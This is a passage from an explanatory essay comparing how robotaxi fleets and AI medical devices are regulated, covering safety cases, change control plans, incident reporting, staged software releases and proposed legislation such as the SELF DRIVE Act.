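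Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law, and the company has 72 hours to respond. Depending on the permit, companies must also report failures of the driving system and vehicles that get stuck, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). These rules should bring more near misses into official records, though a police notice depends on an officer seeing the violation.

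The medical rules are stricter about updates. A manufacturer that makes a significant change to a cleared device normally needs a new clearance. FDA's target for reviewing one is 90 days, not counting the time the company takes to answer questions. Congress and FDA created the predetermined change control plan to avoid repeated reviews of AI models. In the plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what results would be good enough, and assesses the risks. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make those changes without a new clearance.

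Under such a plan, the maker of the night-ward camera might retrain the model on infrared pictures and release the new version only if it detects at least 90% of staged falls and raises no more false alarms than before. The FDA would not need to review each version. The plan would not cover replacing the camera with radar or making many of the repairs needed for unforeseen conditions, though these repairs may be the most urgent.

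Car companies in the United States can generally release new driving software without federal review. Regulation 185 will make this harder in countries that approve vehicles in advance, and officials are still working out the details. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed auditing how companies manage their AI, including data, testing and changes, so that authorities would not have to repeat the approval for every model update. Japan raised concerns about end-to-end systems, in which one AI model does everything from perception to decision. With such a model, investigators may struggle to reproduce a failure or find its cause, and it is hard to argue that an update affects only one function.

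Hospitals have the most local power to stop a system. A nurse can switch off a faulty monitor and a hospital can withdraw every unit the same day, although somebody then has to watch the patients. San Francisco has no such power over robotaxis, because the state issues the permits. *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026) reports that the city took its concerns to the federal government after the power cut of December 2025 and traffic jams on 4 July 2026. The state has used its power forcefully, barring Waymo from California's freeways. NHTSA and FDA can both order recalls, but companies usually start them themselves.

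Stopping thousands of vehicles at once is also dangerous if they stop in the road. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission has proposed requiring an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures. Britain has suggested considering rules on what a car must do when expected remote support does not arrive. Both ideas apply directly to the San Francisco power cut, and it is a little surprising that the first version of the regulation left them for later.

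### Two fragments of a safety case

A full safety case can contain hundreds of claims. The two examples below are invented, but each shows the main parts of a safety case and a fact that would invalidate its argument.

| | Driverless taxi | Ward oxygen monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The taxi illegally passes fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses | At least 99.5% of low-oxygen alarms reach a nurse's phone within 30 seconds |
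| Argument | The software recognises the bus and holds the car until the bus's signals end | The monitor sends each alarm over the hospital's wireless network, which covers the ward |
| Evidence | 3,000 test encounters without a violation | 600 test alarms from all over the ward, all on time |
| Stated assumption | Only the end of the signals can release a waiting car | Coverage stays as it was during the test |
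| Fact that invalidates it | A remote assistant's wrong answer can also release the car | Builders put up a lead-lined wall for a new X-ray room |

By the rule of three, the evidence is just enough to support each claim with 95% confidence. But the taxi's test encounters involved only the software. A remote assistant can also release the car, as happened in Austin, and the 3,000 encounters provide no evidence about stops where the car requests help. The claim might still be true, but to find out, the company needs to know how often cars request help and how often the answers are wrong. If cars requested help at 5% of stops and 4% of the answers wrongly released them, these errors alone would cause one violation in every 500 stops.

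The monitor has not changed, but if nurses now spend six minutes of every hour behind the lead-lined wall, about 10% of alarms will not reach them in time, compared with the 0.5% in the claim. The hospital could install another wireless access point, or have the system send an alarm to a second nurse when the first phone does not confirm receipt. Either would be cheap, but someone has to realize that the building work affects the alarms. Writing the assumption down helps because the hospital can then give the builders' manager a short list of things to ask about before work begins.

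A written list is easy to forget, so companies that follow UL 4600 also attach measurements, called safety performance indicators, to their claims. These should show when a claim or assumption no longer holds. A hospital monitor could record how long each alarm takes to reach a phone, so the hospital would see any delays within days.

An indicator has to measure the behavior that the claim is about. The European Commission presented research on indicators for automated driving that used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead distinguished crashes from normal driving quite well, with an area under the curve of 0.883. But a car can keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead while both illegally pass a stopped school bus. To check the claim about the taxi, the company would have to count the stopped school buses its taxis encounter and the times they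 pass one illegally.

### Release before proof

Some regulators, researchers and safety groups want independent proof before a system reaches the public, further checks at each site, and approvals that expire. Companies and their supporters reply that waiting also leads to deaths if the system is already better on average than what it replaces.

Debate in Congress centres on the SELF DRIVE Act. As drafted in January 2026, the bill would require a safety case for each version of an automated driving system, but the company would certify the safety case without prior approval and hand it over only on request (Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026)). States could not ban the sale of a system that had a safety case. Smart Cities Dive reports that Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety called these provisions "problematic" because companies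 would not have to submit the documents routinely. Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026) reports that a House panel advanced the bill in February, and that Gus Bilirakis, who chairs the House subcommittee responsible, said autonomous vehicles could save lives by reducing human error.

In June it was still unclear whether the full committee would agree on a bill, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). A separate bill with federal rules for driverless trucks had passed another House committee by 62 votes to 2. It is also uncertain whether the SELF DRIVE Act would have stopped California from closing its freeways to Waymo. According to Sidley, the draft may leave states some power over vehicles already in use.

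The companies' argument has merit in Waymo's case. EVwire's figures imply that Waymo's vehicles had about 3.2 fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would have had. If the fleet drives 4 million miles a week and those miles replace average human driving, a three-month suspension would cause about 170 extra injury crashes. A regulator who demanded proof about every rare condition before lifting the suspension would never let the fleet back on the road.

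But regulators can usually restrict where a fleet drives instead of stopping it entirely. Suppose a weakness affects 1% of the miles, and the company keeps its cars off those roads until it has a tested repair. Even if the cars were as safe there as elsewhere, the restriction would cause only about one extra injury crash every eight weeks. If they are worse than human drivers there, it would prevent crashes. So although a good average safety record is a strong reason to keep a fleet running, it is a weak reason to let the cars drive where they have repeatedly failed.

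The two sides also use different standards of acceptable risk. Abbaspour and colleagues list several that developers can choose from under ISO 21448. One is a positive risk balance, which requires the overall safety benefit to outweigh any new risks. A fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes easily meets this standard, regardless of how it behaves around school buses. Another requires risk to be as low as reasonably practicable, so a company must still fix the school-bus problem if it can do so at reasonable cost. A third, minimal endogenous mortality, limits how much a new technology may add to people's ordinary risk of death. It seems sensible to use the first standard to decide whether a fleet may operate and the second to decide what the company must fix, and doing so would settle part of the dispute.

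The case for fast approval is weaker on hospital wards, because it is less clear that monitoring helps patients on average. Delaying a device leads to deaths only if the device would have saved lives, and a device that mostly adds false alarms may do harm by taking nurses away from other patients. The case is stronger in places such as rural Thailand, where the alternative to an imperfect eye-screening model may be no screening at all.

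Local validation is also imprecise at hospitals with few cases. If a small hospital has 40 sepsis cases in a year and a model flags 24 of them, or 60%, the model's true detection rate could plausibly lie between 45% and 74%. A year of data would not be enough to distinguish a mediocre model from a good one. A local check can still identify a very poor model, such as the kidney model that did no better than chance, and hospitals could combine their results to detect smaller differences in performance.

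In the EU, certificates for medical devices last at most five years. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed replacing this limit with periodic reviews. A fixed term suits the problem poorly, since the pandemic changed the mix of patients in hospitals within weeks, while some devices work unchanged for a decade. It would make more sense for an approval to expire when one of its stated assumptions no longer holds.

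The other argument for speed is that a company can repair every car within days. Waymo installed its first school-bus fix across the fleet in under two weeks, while many healthcare organisations were still using Epic's first sepsis model three years after the second came out. Fast repair is a large advantage, but a software release had also introduced the school-bus error.

Releasing new software in stages reduces how often a new error occurs while still giving engineers a good chance of finding it. Suppose an update introduces an error that occurs once in 200,000 miles. In a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, the error would occur about 60 times in three weeks. If only 5% of the cars had the update, it would occur about three times, with a 95% chance of at least one occurrence for engineers to find. Staged release would be wrong for an urgent repair, because 95% of the cars would keep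 the old fault for another three weeks.

### What each sector could borrow

Road regulators could borrow the pre-agreed update plan. A robotaxi company would list the kinds of change it expects to make, the tests each change must pass and the functions each change must not disturb. A release that changed how the car predicts other road users' movements would then have to pass the school-bus tests before it reached the fleet. The company could still send out emergency repairs at once and explain them afterwards. Regulators would need the expertise to judge such a plan, but they would not have to review every release.

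Road regulators could also adopt the medical rule on malfunctions. Companies would then have to report any event that would be likely to cause serious injury if repeated, such as driving past a stopped school bus or into a closed lane, even when nobody was hurt. The rule would have to define these events carefully, because a fleet that brakes safely for thousands of minor surprises could overwhelm the regulator with reports.

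Hospitals could gain most by copying how driverless fleets collect data. The SELF DRIVE Act would require companies to report every quarter, for at least five years, how many miles their systems drive. If makers of connected monitors similarly reported patient-days of use, the FDA could calculate failure rates instead of guessing whether a rise in failure reports reflects more failures or more patients. Devices could also keep the raw signal from the minutes around an alarm, as cars keep camera images, so that engineers could check for poor contact or radio interference. Patient privacy and storage costs are obstacles, but a few minutes of signal takes up little space.

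Hospitals could also impose quick, narrow restrictions, as Waymo did after its flood incident. If a hospital learned that paracetamol interferes with one type of glucose sensor, it could switch patients with that sensor to blood tests the same day, for as long as they take the drug. Everyone else could keep using the insulin pump.
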